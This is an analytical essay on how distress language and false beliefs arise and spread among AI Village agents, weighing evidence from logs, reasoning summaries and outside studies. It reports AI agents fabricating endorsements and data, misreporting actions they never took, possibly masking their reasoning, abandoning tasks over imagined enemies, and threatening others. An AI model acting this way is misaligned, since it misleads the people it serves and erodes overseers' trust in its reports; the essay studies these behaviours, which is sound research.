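The chat contains exactly what the other agents read, so it is the best record for tracing how a claim spread, but it doesn't reliably show what happened on an agent's computer. Gemini was once doing very well at an idle game (one that largely plays itself) but gave up because the screen would not scroll. Tekofsky points out in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that there was nothing to scroll. Anyone who read only Gemini's complaint would have thought it had found another broken page.

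The chat also doesn't include what agents type into other websites. Gemini wrote its July 2025 plea on Telegraph during a computer session, so a search of chat messages could miss the Village's best-known example of distress language.

An agent's memory file can contain contradictory entries, so it can't simply be read as a list of the agent's beliefs. In autumn 2025 the charity Heifer International turned down a benefits-screening tool the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity must have reviewed the tool to decline it, and told the others that this was "social proof". Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection and understood it correctly. Tekofsky found both the rejection and the social-proof claim in Opus's memory. Opus went on to tell people by email that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally". Opus did not state any intention to lie in its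 reasoning.

Someone who found only one of those entries would have misjudged what Opus was likely to do. Gemini's file may likewise have kept older entries about the adversary alongside its June 2026 retraction.

Screenshots come closest to showing what happened, so AI Digest advises researchers to check an agent's narration against them. They can still be misread. *The Best Lack All Conviction* recounts how Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly decided that it had hallucinated its blog reply. The page showed a comment icon with a "1" next to it, but when Opus clicked on the icon, it got an empty reply form and took that as proof that there was no reply.

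The dataset's daily and goal summaries, about 800 in all, are the easiest records to read but the weakest evidence. They omit what happened inside the computer sessions and may exaggerate moods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the daily summaries in 2025, and the organisers called them "so dramatic" in their introduction to *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. AI Digest's page on the June 2026 intervention says Gemini had been "stuck in a paranoid loop", but that phrase shouldn't count as distress language because Gemini didn't write it.

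### Breezy reasoning and dire messages

The Village's record of an agent's private reasoning is also an imperfect guide to its state. By February 2026, Kozobarich and Horwitz had noticed a new voice in the published reasoning of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, with cursing, quirky sayings, frequent use of the phrase "easy peasy", and failures often treated as simple misclicks. But in the chat and in their memory files, both agents kept reporting bugs and persecution.

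In one case, an agent's reasoning was nastier than its chat messages. During a competitive goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated the agents that were ahead of it. In its published reasoning at the time, it called DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "smug bastards" and added, "I'll get them."

Kozobarich and Horwitz consider two explanations. One is that a second, smaller model summarises Gemini's raw reasoning and adds its own voice. They have seen what they believe is a leaked prompt with instructions for this model to write as if it were the one having the thoughts. Some of the published reasoning also began with phrases like "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today", which a model instructed to impersonate Gemini would be more likely to write than Gemini itself. The other explanation is "strategic masking", in which Gemini hides what it thinks. In that case, Gemini would know that it was misclicking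 but still report a platform failure.

There is a good case that the change in tone came from a second model summarising the Geminis' reasoning. Both Geminis changed their voice at about the same time. A new summariser would explain that, whereas two models released months apart are unlikely to have started hiding their thoughts together. Tekofsky also calls the Village's records of reasoning "chain of thought summaries".

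However, a new summariser could have changed the tone and still reported the content accurately. It might even be more accurate than the old one, in which case the remarks about misclicks came from Gemini, not the summariser.

The memory files are evidence against masking. An agent that wanted to save face might report false bugs to its colleagues, but it would gain nothing by writing them into its own notes, where they would mislead it the next day. Gemini's honesty elsewhere is weaker evidence. Tekofsky found its seven outreach emails truthful, when the Claude agents were inventing endorsements, and named it the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far". But in August 2026 the organisers wrote in *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* that Geminis "will casually make up data".

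Google could probably settle the question by reading the raw reasoning from those sessions. It could also run the same passage through the summariser several times and see whether the contempt for DeepSeek appears each time.

Outsiders could test whether the misclick explanation came from Gemini or from the summariser by checking what Gemini did next. They could collect failed clicks and sort them by whether the published reasoning blamed a misclick or a bug. If the explanation came from Gemini, Gemini should look up the button's position again and re-aim more often after summaries that blamed a misclick than after those that blamed a bug. If the summariser added it, Gemini's next actions should be much the same in both groups. If Gemini re-aimed and then told the chat that the button was broken, that would be the best evidence for masking so far.

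Until someone does this, a single line of Gemini's reasoning is weak evidence. For example, AI Village reported a line from 22 June about working with the most "hesitant" agents, but "hesitant" could be the summariser's word rather than Gemini's.

### Scoring the tone of the chat

Counts over many messages might be more reliable than single lines. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* (September 2025) compared the tone of 12 agents over the Village's first 24 weeks. Its main tool was VADER, a word list that scores each word for how positive or negative it is. A program looks up the words in a text, adjusts for words like "not" and "very", and calculates how much of the text is positive, negative or neutral.

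By this measure, all the agents were mostly neutral and less than 6% negative. Grok 4 was the most negative and GPT-4o the least. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had published a plea for help, was barely more negative than o3 and less negative than Claude Opus 4.1. Using a second word list, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, Tekofsky found that all the agents used positive words most and expressed almost no disgust.

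So either Gemini was no more distressed than the other agents, or the method can't detect the kind of distress it showed. The second is more likely, because Gemini had sent more messages than any other agent, and two bad weeks barely change an average over all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's 10,000 messages are 5% negative on average. If 200 of them were instead despairing messages that were 20% negative, the average would rise only to 5.3%.

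Word lists also don't account for what a message is about. VADER scores "help" as a positive word, so a plea for help can score as more positive than a bug report, and "I will wait" scores as neutral however often an agent repeats it. An agent calmly fixing a program can score as negative because it keeps writing "error" and "failed". If Tekofsky scored only the chat, as the rest of the article suggests, the "trapped AI" plea was not in the data.

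The agents being compared had also done different amounts and kinds of work. Grok 4 and Opus 4.1 had each run for 50 hours or less, compared with over 200 for Gemini, and had taken part only in the later goals. Those goals included a debating tournament and a lot of bug-hunting, so the two agents' higher scores may reflect the work they were given rather than a difference between the agents.

Tekofsky's chart of Gemini over time is more useful because it compares the agent with itself. Gemini's negative score peaked around 15 July, which Tekofsky describes as the end of the competition and around the time of the plea. But Gemini published the plea on 9 July, and staff visited the next day. If the peak's date is exact, Gemini's language was most negative several days after help arrived. The peak could also appear late because of how Tekofsky smoothed the curve.

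### Searching 109,000 reasoning summaries

In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the organisers had run 16 models without noticing a "smoking gun" for deception, meaning a case where an agent stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then did. The organisers then reviewed 109,000 reasoning summaries. In February 2026, Tekofsky reported that they had found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for instance by giving a fake web address or reporting an action it never took. That is about one summary in 1,700, rare enough for regular watchers to miss.

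A search for distress could adopt this review's scale and its requirement that each case include both a statement and a matching act. The scale matters because a few striking episodes can't show that something is absent from the Village. A case of distress would be an agent that writes that the platform is hopeless and then abandons a task it could have done. Such a search would also test Kozobarich and Horwitz's claim that the Claude agents had learned to be helpless.

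Cases are so rare that false alarms could outnumber them. If the first pass wrongly flags one in a thousand of the 109,000 summaries, it produces 109 false alarms, compared with the 64 real cases the organisers found. A person therefore has to read everything the first pass flags. Tekofsky's report gives no figure for false alarms or missed cases. The count of 64 also depends on accurate summaries, and a summariser could wrongly add or leave out an intention to deceive, just as it could a curse.

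### The public dataset

Outside researchers have been able to do this kind of work since June 2026, when Binksmith announced that the Village's data was open to them. Besides the 1.14 million turns of computer use, the dataset contains about 37,000 computer sessions and 233,000 logged events, covering 31 agents and about 45 goals. AI Digest updates it roughly weekly.

Anyone can ask for access to the data, but AI Digest reviews each request by hand. Researchers must agree not to train AI systems on it without written permission and not to try to identify individuals. They must also cite the source and tell AI Digest about anything they publish.

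AI Digest removed passwords and replaced a small number of screenshots that contained personal information. It may release the missing logs of the exact prompts to vetted researchers. Those logs probably wouldn't settle the question about Gemini's reasoning, because the Village never received the raw reasoning if Google summarises it before sending it out.

AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a study of persuasion between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a guest post presenting Gemini as a "Natural Case Study of Compounding Misalignment". AI Digest also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the Village's data, but nobody appears to have published a count of distress language in it.

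In *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, the organisers write that despair pushed Gemini into misalignment and mention a "deeper analysis", which is probably the guest post. To support the claim about despair, an analysis would have to show that the despair came before the misalignment and that the misclicks didn't cause both. The organisers describe Gemini's state in 2026 as "beleaguered" and only "adjacent" to the earlier despair. By then Gemini was ignoring its goals because it believed it had an enemy to fight, which doesn't require despair.

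Large comparisons of agents elsewhere don't fill the gap. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) collected 345,667 recorded runs from 21 benchmarks to characterise agents by what they do. It discarded the runs with several agents, along with other unsuitable ones, and sampled 27,803 runs from 80 models.

### A measure of distress

A usable measure of distress language would need a rule for what counts. The rule could include any text in which an agent describes itself or its present situation as trapped, broken, hopeless or persecuted, and exclude a complaint about one button, however angry. Some examples from Gemini show where the line would fall.

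| Text | Distress? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is "completely isolated" | Yes | Describes its whole situation as hopeless |
| Its environment is "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" | Yes | Claims that something is singling it out |
| A chess site has "game-breaking bugs" | No | Names a fault that someone could check |
| "I will wait", many times over | No | Repetitive, but makes no claim about its state |
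| A despairing character in its web serial | No | Fiction |

The last row matters for the later months, when Gemini was pasting whole manuscripts into the chat.

The results also depend on what is counted. The dataset's example program shows that the Claude agents had used the word "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined, but this compares totals, so it partly reflects how much each group wrote. A rate per hour of running time avoids this problem. By November 2026 Gemini had sent 43,181 messages, according to AI Digest, or about 21 an hour. Counting the share of hours that contain any distress language would be better still, because an agent stuck in a loop can post the same SOS twenty times in an hour.

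A second rater should then code a sample of the same messages without seeing the first rater's answers, the agent's name or the date. Simple agreement is misleading here. Suppose each rater marks 50 of 1,000 messages as distress, and 35 of those are the same messages. They agree on 970 of the 1,000, or 97%. But two raters who each marked 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by taking the agreement above chance and dividing it by the most there could have been:

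κ = (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.68

That is decent agreement but much less impressive than 97%, and the raters would need to discuss the 30 messages on which they differed.

The last step is to compare distress with what was going wrong on the agent's computer in the same hour. The agents' own bug reports aren't reliable enough for this, since agents failed to reproduce 48% of those they tested in September 2025. A rater could instead mark each click's coordinates on the screenshot taken just before it and check whether they fall on the button. A miss is the agent's error, but if the click landed and nothing happened, or if a correct command returned an error, the bug may be real. Gemini averages 176 computer actions an hour, so a 100-hour sample has about 17,600 actions, which would take one person about 49 hours to check at ten seconds each.

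If Gemini's distress rose mainly in hours with real faults, much of it would be reasonable complaint. If it rose with misclicks, the likely cause would be Gemini blaming its surroundings for its own errors. If it stayed high even in hours when almost everything worked, that would suggest the cause was its memory or a role it had taken up. The researcher would have to analyse the hours before and after each scaffold change separately.

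## Experiments and other agent populations: do moods and false beliefs pass between agents?

We can't tell from the Village's logs how much one agent influenced another, because nobody ran the same agents separately for comparison. Researchers elsewhere have had more control. Some scripted the other agents' messages and counted how often a model changed its answer. Others watched thousands of agents on a social network, or ten in a simulated town. Their evidence is much stronger for the spread of false beliefs than of moods.

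### False answers that survive in memory

The "Mandela effect" is a false memory shared by many people, named after those who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models for a similar effect, using 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question alone, read a conversation in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer, and then answered again. The main measure was the share of a model's initially correct answers that became wrong.

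The experiment varied the makeup of the group and the delay before the model answered. In some conversations, the other agents had no assigned roles and backed each other up. In others, five agents had assigned roles: one proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one pointed to the consensus, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before agreeing. The model sometimes answered right after the conversation and sometimes later, when it saw only a short summary of the conversation's conclusions, much as a Village agent sees its memory file after a consolidation.

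| Model | Group without roles, answering at once | Group without roles, answering from the summary | Group with roles, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 99% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the Village's "trapped AI" message, was not unusually easy to mislead. Nine of the 13 models did worse than Gemini when answering straight after a conversation with the group without roles. Most of Gemini's errors remained after the switch to a summary, while almost all of GPT-5's disappeared.

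This supports one part of the explanation for Gemini's beliefs in the Village, that a note can preserve a false claim after the evidence behind it is gone. It gives less support to the idea that memory strengthens a belief. In the group without roles, 12 of the 13 models made fewer of these errors when working from the summary than from the conversation itself. However, the models read one summary once, whereas a Village agent rereads its notes for months and records new misclicks in them.

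The fourth condition, a summary of a conversation with assigned roles, is hard to use because its published figures conflict. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost only 1.7% of its right answers, which would raise its overall error rate from 17.6% to 19% at most, but they also report an overall error rate of 39.3%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models have the same problem.

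In tests of group size with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single agent arguing for the wrong answer was enough to overturn about 37% of right answers. Seven agents overturned about 56%, and adding more had little further effect. This fits what happened in the Village, where one agent's mistake started the search for a list of 93 contacts.

Groups with assigned roles were most persuasive at six members. With nine or more, the models made slightly fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues think the large, coordinated group made the models suspicious. If so, a crowd repeating one message may be a poor way to correct an agent. The 15 agents who tried to help Gemini in June 2026 disagreed about what to do, so they at least didn't sound coordinated.

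Making a model more sceptical helped, but could also make it reject correct advice. When the researchers told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer before considering the others' answers, its losses to the group without roles fell from 46% to 18%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting a misleading group. Its losses to the group with roles fell from 99% to 18%, but it then abandoned 38.5% of its right answers even when the other agents argued for those same answers. Adding examples of accepting good advice cut that figure to 1.1%, while losses to a misleading group rose only to 21.5%. An agent that had learned only to distrust its colleagues would probably have been harder to talk out of a belief in an adversary.

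In the quiz, the models answered from what they had learned in training and had no way to check. A Village agent has no prior knowledge of whether a particular button works, which should make it easier to mislead. But it can also click the button to find out, which should make it harder to mislead, at least if it clicks accurately. The study also measured only answers, so a model's score would be the same whether it adopted a false claim cheerfully or gloomily.

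### Alarm in a simulated crowd

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, July 2026) tested moods more directly, by placing between 10 and 26 simulated people in spaces such as a concert and a building with an alarm. A language model, usually Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, controlled each person's feelings and expressions. About every three seconds, the model received a description of the person's personality, current feelings and recent memories, and of what nearby people were visibly doing. It then returned two numbers between −1 and 1, one for how pleasant the person's mood was and one for how agitated the person felt, and chose a facial expression, gesture, sound and way of moving.

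The software had no rule that copied a feeling from one character to another. Alarm could spread only if the model, after reading about a frightened neighbour, made its own character frightened too. Durupinar counted a character as panicking when its pleasantness score was below 0 and its agitation score was above 0.35.

In the clearest test, 26 people stood in a lane 80 metres long. A cluster of four at one end had very anxious personalities and started out panicked. Over 30 runs, the alarm spread away from them at about one metre per second. Of the people within 12 metres, 97% panicked at some point, but this fell to 69%, 31%, 21% and 15% in successive 12-metre bands. On average, the alarm travelled 63% of the way down the line, ranging from 19% to the full length.

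Durupinar then hid the signals to test whether they spread the panic. People spent 60% of the time in panic when they could perceive all their neighbours' expressions, but only 9% when they could perceive none. Voices alone produced 48%, gestures 31%, movement 17% and faces 16%. This is good evidence of transmission, because the crowds and the starting panic were the same each time and only the signals changed.

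People saw alarmed gestures more often than fearful faces, but the gestures also had more effect when seen. Someone who could see an alarmed gesture was panicking 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a fearful face. The model's stated reasons suggest this was because it took a neighbour shielding themselves as a sign of danger nearby, but a fearful face as a sign of how the neighbour felt. Some of the apparent spread of mood was therefore the spread of a belief about the surroundings. In the Village, a message that the platform is failing could likewise alarm other agents more than a message that its author is desperate.

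Calm people helped only a little. In the building with the alarm, one of 24 people started in a panic. With no calm people added, the rest spent 77% of the time in panic. Replacing two ordinary people with calm, organised ones reduced this to 75%, and replacing four reduced it to 69%. Visible signs of alarm fell further, from 46% to 31%. The calm people called out reassurance almost constantly but could offer nothing else. In the Village, by contrast, other agents suggested tests, and Gemini stopped believing in an adversary after the tests worked.

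Personality made more difference than the calm minority did. In another version of the building test, where nobody started in a panic, a crowd with low average anxiety was still in panic 30% of the time, mostly without showing it, and a very anxious crowd was in panic 92% of the time. So a group can become alarmed together because its members share a disposition, even if no single agent sets it off. A shared disposition could also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both complained of a hostile environment.

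The choice of model also mattered. When Durupinar repeated the lane test 20 times with GPT-4o-mini, no agent outside the original cluster panicked. But the cluster itself displayed alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% under Gemini. GPT-4o-mini was therefore bad at staying visibly frightened when instructed to, and the test leaves open whether it would have caught alarm from another agent.

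The prompt made some emotional influence likely, as Durupinar acknowledges. It told the model to play a person in a crowd, gave that person feelings, and asked how those feelings had changed. Village agents receive no such request. The runs with stated lengths lasted from about 50 seconds to three minutes, and each simulated person remembered only the last six events, or roughly 15 to 20 seconds. The experiment shows that a language model can pass alarm along when its task is to portray emotional people, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent trying to sell T-shirts would do so over several weeks.

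### Fear and hostility on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is a better place to look for moods that no experimenter assigned. It resembles Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. For *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), Dube, Zhu and colleagues collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents from the network's first 23 days. They used a small language model to label each English text as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions.

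Between 68% and 76% of direct replies were neutral, whatever the emotion of the post. Of the remaining replies to fearful posts, 48% were also fearful and 23% were joyful. That is roughly 11% to 15% and 5% to 7% of all direct replies to fearful posts, respectively.

Fear was common everywhere, which weakens this evidence of contagion. It made up 43% of all non-neutral comments, only five percentage points below its share in replies to fearful posts. The gap is wider when compared with joyful posts, where 32% of non-neutral replies were fearful. Much of the fear was also in formulaic text. When the researchers removed repetitive and promotional material, fear fell from 43% to 25% of the posts and comments that expressed an emotion.

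Dube and colleagues interpret the pattern differently, arguing that agents redirect emotions towards a default tone instead of echoing them, partly because their instructions tell them to be warm. They also write that fear was the most common emotional reply to posts of every kind, but in their data joyful posts drew more joyful replies (43%) than fearful replies (32%). For both fearful and joyful posts, the most common emotion in the replies matched the post's.

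These figures give little evidence that replies generally soothed fearful agents. A reply labelled joyful could be reassurance, stock praise, irony or a change of subject, and the researchers' categories allow for all of these. One agent did write a post for "stressed agents" recommending ten minutes of daily meditation. In the comments, one agent posted the same promotional link four times.

The emotion labels are also too unreliable to support fine distinctions. They matched the majority view of human raters on 50.5% of the posts checked, and human judgments on 63.6% of the comments. Cohen's kappa was only 0.22 for posts and 0.23 for comments. Most disagreements were over whether a text was neutral or mildly emotional. Such errors could easily produce a difference of five percentage points.

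Many agents could also have sounded distressed without influencing each other. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that starts each agent with files describing its identity. One line reads "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." Dube and colleagues argue that sentences like this lead models to write about impermanence and loss, because people in their training data wrote that way about similar conditions. In a sample of about 210 fearful posts, existential anxiety was the largest specific category, at 19.5%, while concrete technical risks made up 6.2%. Gemini's complaints in the Village, by contrast, were mostly about software.

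A mood also has less chance of lasting on Moltbook than in the Village. By default, OpenClaw doesn't save what an agent reads on the site, so the agent forgets another agent's despair unless it chooses to make a note. Village agents regularly save notes. The researchers inspected one Moltbook agent closely and found that a typical post made up less than 1% of its prompt.

A larger study of Moltbook, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), looked at hostility in about a million posts and three million comments by 148,335 agents from the site's first month. A language model judged whether each text was openly antagonistic towards another agent. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% when it was not.

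Hostility on Moltbook tends to cluster, but that doesn't prove that one agent provoked another. A post on a divisive subject could attract hostile comments even if the post itself were polite. To separate the effect of tone from that of subject, a researcher would need to compare replies to hostile and polite posts on the same subject, either by finding such posts or by publishing versions that differ only in tone.

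Feng and colleagues also found less anger on Moltbook than on Reddit. Most hostile comments received no reply, which they describe as a habit of shunning hostile agents. But about 66% of posts received no comments, and replies to comments were rare whatever their tone, so the lack of replies is weak evidence that agents shun hostility.

The same data include complaints about the platform. On 9 February 2026, agents published 356,389 nearly identical posts for creating digital tokens, 96% of everything posted that day. Feng and colleagues found 886 other posts discussing this activity in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. Unlike most of the Village's bug reports, these complaints were justified. Some came from communities that had received none of the token posts, so the complaints seem to have spread beyond the agents affected by the spam, although those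 agents could have seen it elsewhere on the site.

It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. Dube and colleagues cite an analysis by Ning Li in which 54.8% of Moltbook agents showed signs of human influence and four accounts produced 32% of all comments. An owner can tell an agent to write a despairing post, or write the despair into its identity file. A frightened reply might then reflect its owner's instructions more than the post it answers.

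### Simulated towns built on different models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Village in length and in what its agents remember. It ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. The agents had jobs, homes and three kinds of lasting memory. They could vote on laws, write blogs, rob each other and set fire to buildings. They had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The towns were otherwise the same at the start.

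| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Researchers' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | Stability |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | Shared hallucination |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | Collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | Dysfunction |
| All four | 3 | Medium | Complexity |

These results come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same general outcomes but different numbers. The differences between models are large enough to be convincing, though all four were cheaper, faster models rather than their makers' best.

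None of this measured distress. The researchers defined "collapse" as losing more than half of the agents before the end. They tracked eleven indicators, including survival, crime, voting, public writing and relationships, but none for despair or withdrawal. In the GPT-5-mini town, the agents cast no votes, wrote only 12 public posts and all died, and only 21% of the standard tools ever had three or more users. This looks the most like withdrawal, but the agents may simply have been bad at working out how to stay alive. The label "dysfunction" also fits the town poorly, since the researchers' definition requires the population to have survived.

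The Gemini town most closely matches the Village's problem with false beliefs. Akkil and colleagues use the term "shared hallucination" for elaborate stories that agents maintain together without support from the town's records. One agent said it had rewritten the credit ledger, a claim the researchers could not verify and that no tool made possible. This resembles the confident technical jargon that Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed in the Village's Gemini agents. But all ten agents in the town were copies of one model, so each might have invented the same sort of story without hearing it from another.

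The mixed town offers a better-documented case that closely resembles the Village's missing mailing list. After most of its agents had died, the survivors proposed creating a new one called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented. Lux never appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival. They passed a welcome protocol, and two Claude agents published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything, which suggests the mood was hopeful. An official-looking record made the mistake easier to believe, as did the empty file named after the 93 contacts in the Village.

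Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from copies of the same model in the other towns. Prohibited acts made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. One Claude agent, Kade, committed no offences in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. Kade threatened the Gemini agent and then stole from it twice.

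Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents take on the standards of those around them. Kade's three offences could equally be retaliation, since all of them were against the agent that had burned its home. The fall among the Grok agents is larger, but only three of them lived in the mixed town, and they had fewer other Grok agents to fight. Neither case shows a model taking on another agent's mood, but both show that testing a model among copies of itself can mislead us about how it will behave among other models.

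The other Claude agent in the mixed town, Lovely, is a small counterexample to the idea that Claude agents become helpless around troubled Geminis. By day 12 most of the other agents were dead or dying and one of the Geminis was still burning buildings, but Lovely kept finding things to do. It published a statistical study of the town, with four predictions to be scored later, and built a monument to the dead from coloured bricks. Lovely's surroundings really were hostile, but its tools worked. The Village's Claudes supposedly gave up because they had come to believe that their tools didn't.

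### How close these settings come to the Village

The studies differ from the Village mainly in where an agent's trouble comes from and how long the agent can remember it.

| Setting | Agents | Length | Source of the mood or claim | Memory of other agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Xu and colleagues | One model facing a scripted group | One conversation | Researchers' script | At most one summary |
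| Crowd, Durupinar | 10 to 26 | About one to three minutes where stated | Personalities and feelings set by prompt | Six recent events |
| Moltbook, Dube and colleagues and Feng and colleagues | 47,379 and 148,335 | 23 days and one month | Identity files, human owners and other posts | Usually none |
| Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues | Ten per town | Up to 15 days | Assigned roles, scarce energy and crime | Lasting |
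| AI Village | Four at first, later 27 | Since April 2025 | Weekly goals, misclicks and some real faults | Lasting |

Of the claims about the Village, outside evidence best supports the claim that agents adopt each other's factual errors. The quiz shows this under controlled conditions, including for the exact model behind the Village's best-known agent, and the wait for Lux shows something similar among agents left to themselves. The effect varied widely between the Village's agents, which is consistent with the quiz, where the group without roles led models to abandon between 15% and 69% of their right answers, depending on the model.

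There is much less evidence that low spirits spread through the Village. The crowd experiment makes it plausible that models can pass alarm to each other, but those models were playing frightened people. A small amount of matching would explain the Moltbook figures, but shared instructions would explain them about equally well. If despair passed easily between agents in ordinary use, Moltbook should have shown a clearer pattern, since it had tens of thousands of agents and plenty of fearful posts, although the agents' poor memory may have hidden it.

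Two striking claims about the Village remain untested. The first is that an agent can come to believe in an adversary after months of failed clicks. The longest controlled run here lasted 15 days, and its agents acted by calling named tools, so they couldn't miss a button by a few pixels. Their enemies were also real: when an automated check in Emergence World flagged one Gemini agent for falsely accusing another of theft and arson, the records showed that the accusation was true. The second claim is that agents stop attempting tasks they could do because a colleague has convinced them that the tools are broken, which none of these studies measured.

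Researchers could test the second claim fairly easily in Emergence World, which Akkil and colleagues built to allow staged failures. Every agent there must end its turn by describing its mood in two or three words, such as "quietly content". A researcher could make one agent's voting tool fail for two weeks while everyone else's kept working, then compare that town with towns in which nothing failed. If the other agents began reporting that voting was broken, a false belief would have spread. If their mood phrases also became more negative, a mood would have spread too. If they stopped trying to vote even though their own tools worked, they would be showing the learned helplessness that Kozobarich and Horwitz describe.

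## What a group running for months adds to tests of a single agent

A language model can write despairing messages, or decide that something is attacking it, with no other agents around. Researchers had seen both before the Village opened in April 2025.

### Breakdowns without a group

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put a single agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and sent a simpler sub-agent to fill the machine. Each model had five runs, each lasting up to 2,000 messages, or five to ten hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218. The one person who tried the task ended with $844.

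Sonnet's shortest run went very differently. Sonnet assumed its stock had arrived when it was still on the way, so the sub-agent could not fill the machine. Sonnet took this for a system failure, wrote to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, and about 18 simulated days into the run Sonnet reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI and listed its remaining $476 as "under attack".

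In the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lasting belief that an enemy was sabotaging its work. No published account describes a Claude model there with a belief like this, though Claude Opus 4.5 once wrongly concluded that someone had hacked it. Claude models seem able to form such a belief, because Sonnet came close in its vending run, without peers or months of memory.

Other models broke down in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, because it had checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived. It threatened the supplier every day, cutting its deadline from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something to do and asked whether it was "forever trapped in this digital prison". These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and every one had runs that went wrong.

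A full memory doesn't explain the failures. The agents saw only the most recent part of their history, up to a fixed limit, plus any notes they chose to look up. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history reached that limit, and Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the models, Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day the history reached the limit and the day sales stopped.

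A later paper, *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), tested nine models for distress by giving them questions and puzzles, some impossible, and rejecting every answer with messages like "No, that's not right." Another model scored the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high. Over eight turns, more than 70% of runs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored high. The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

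Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the nine. In its most emotional reply to the eight-turn puzzles, which scored 6, it called its own performance "abysmal", but unlike Gemma it never became incoherent. It also blamed itself, whereas in the Village it mostly blamed the software. This may be because the puzzles had no buttons to blame and the tester told the model outright that its answer was wrong, while nobody tells an agent whose fault a failed click was.

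The researchers ran two follow-up experiments to find out what drives the distress. In the first, they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue". The puzzles were still impossible, but the average score stayed at about 1.7 instead of climbing. In the second, they kept the rejections but hid the model's earlier replies from it. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies scored high, compared with about 80% when the model could see its earlier replies. Presenting the whole history as a single message made little difference. This is relevant to the Village because its scaffold also includes an agent's past thoughts in a prompt.

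The vending agents broke down even though their only regular prompt was a neutral instruction to continue. Failed tool calls and a shrinking balance may have had the same effect as a rejection. A Village agent is in a similar position when it clicks a button and nothing happens.

The tendency also seems to depend on how a company trains its model. Before the training that turns them into chat assistants, Gemma and two models from other developers, Qwen and OLMo, showed similar levels of distress. That training raised Gemma's level and lowered the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, and its share of high scores fell from 35% to 0.3%. Dhoot and Shah's follow-up, *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, found that Google's next version, Gemma 4, still grew more frustrated with each rejection, but far less than Gemma 3.

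A laboratory can find out in an afternoon, with one model and a script, that some of Google's models are prone to distress. The Village costs much more to run, so it needs some other justification.

### Months of memory and someone to appeal to

A short test would miss how an agent's belief can persist across tasks and change over months. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept believing that the platform was broken as it moved from selling shirts to debating, blogging and chess, and over the months it came to believe it had an enemy. A lone agent can also stay hostile for a long time, as Haiku did in a vending simulation, where it was still threatening its supplier after 77 simulated days. But a vending run has only one task, and the agent's beliefs disappear when the run ends.

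An interview would miss them too. AI Digest gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a questionnaire in a direct conversation outside the Village's sessions. Gemini called being itself "exhilarating", named *House of Leaves* as its favourite book, and asked for a "Village Radio" on which agents could broadcast their thoughts. It didn't mention broken buttons or an adversary. Gemini had no task to fail at in that conversation, so its answers don't show that a copy without Village memories would stay cheerful at work.

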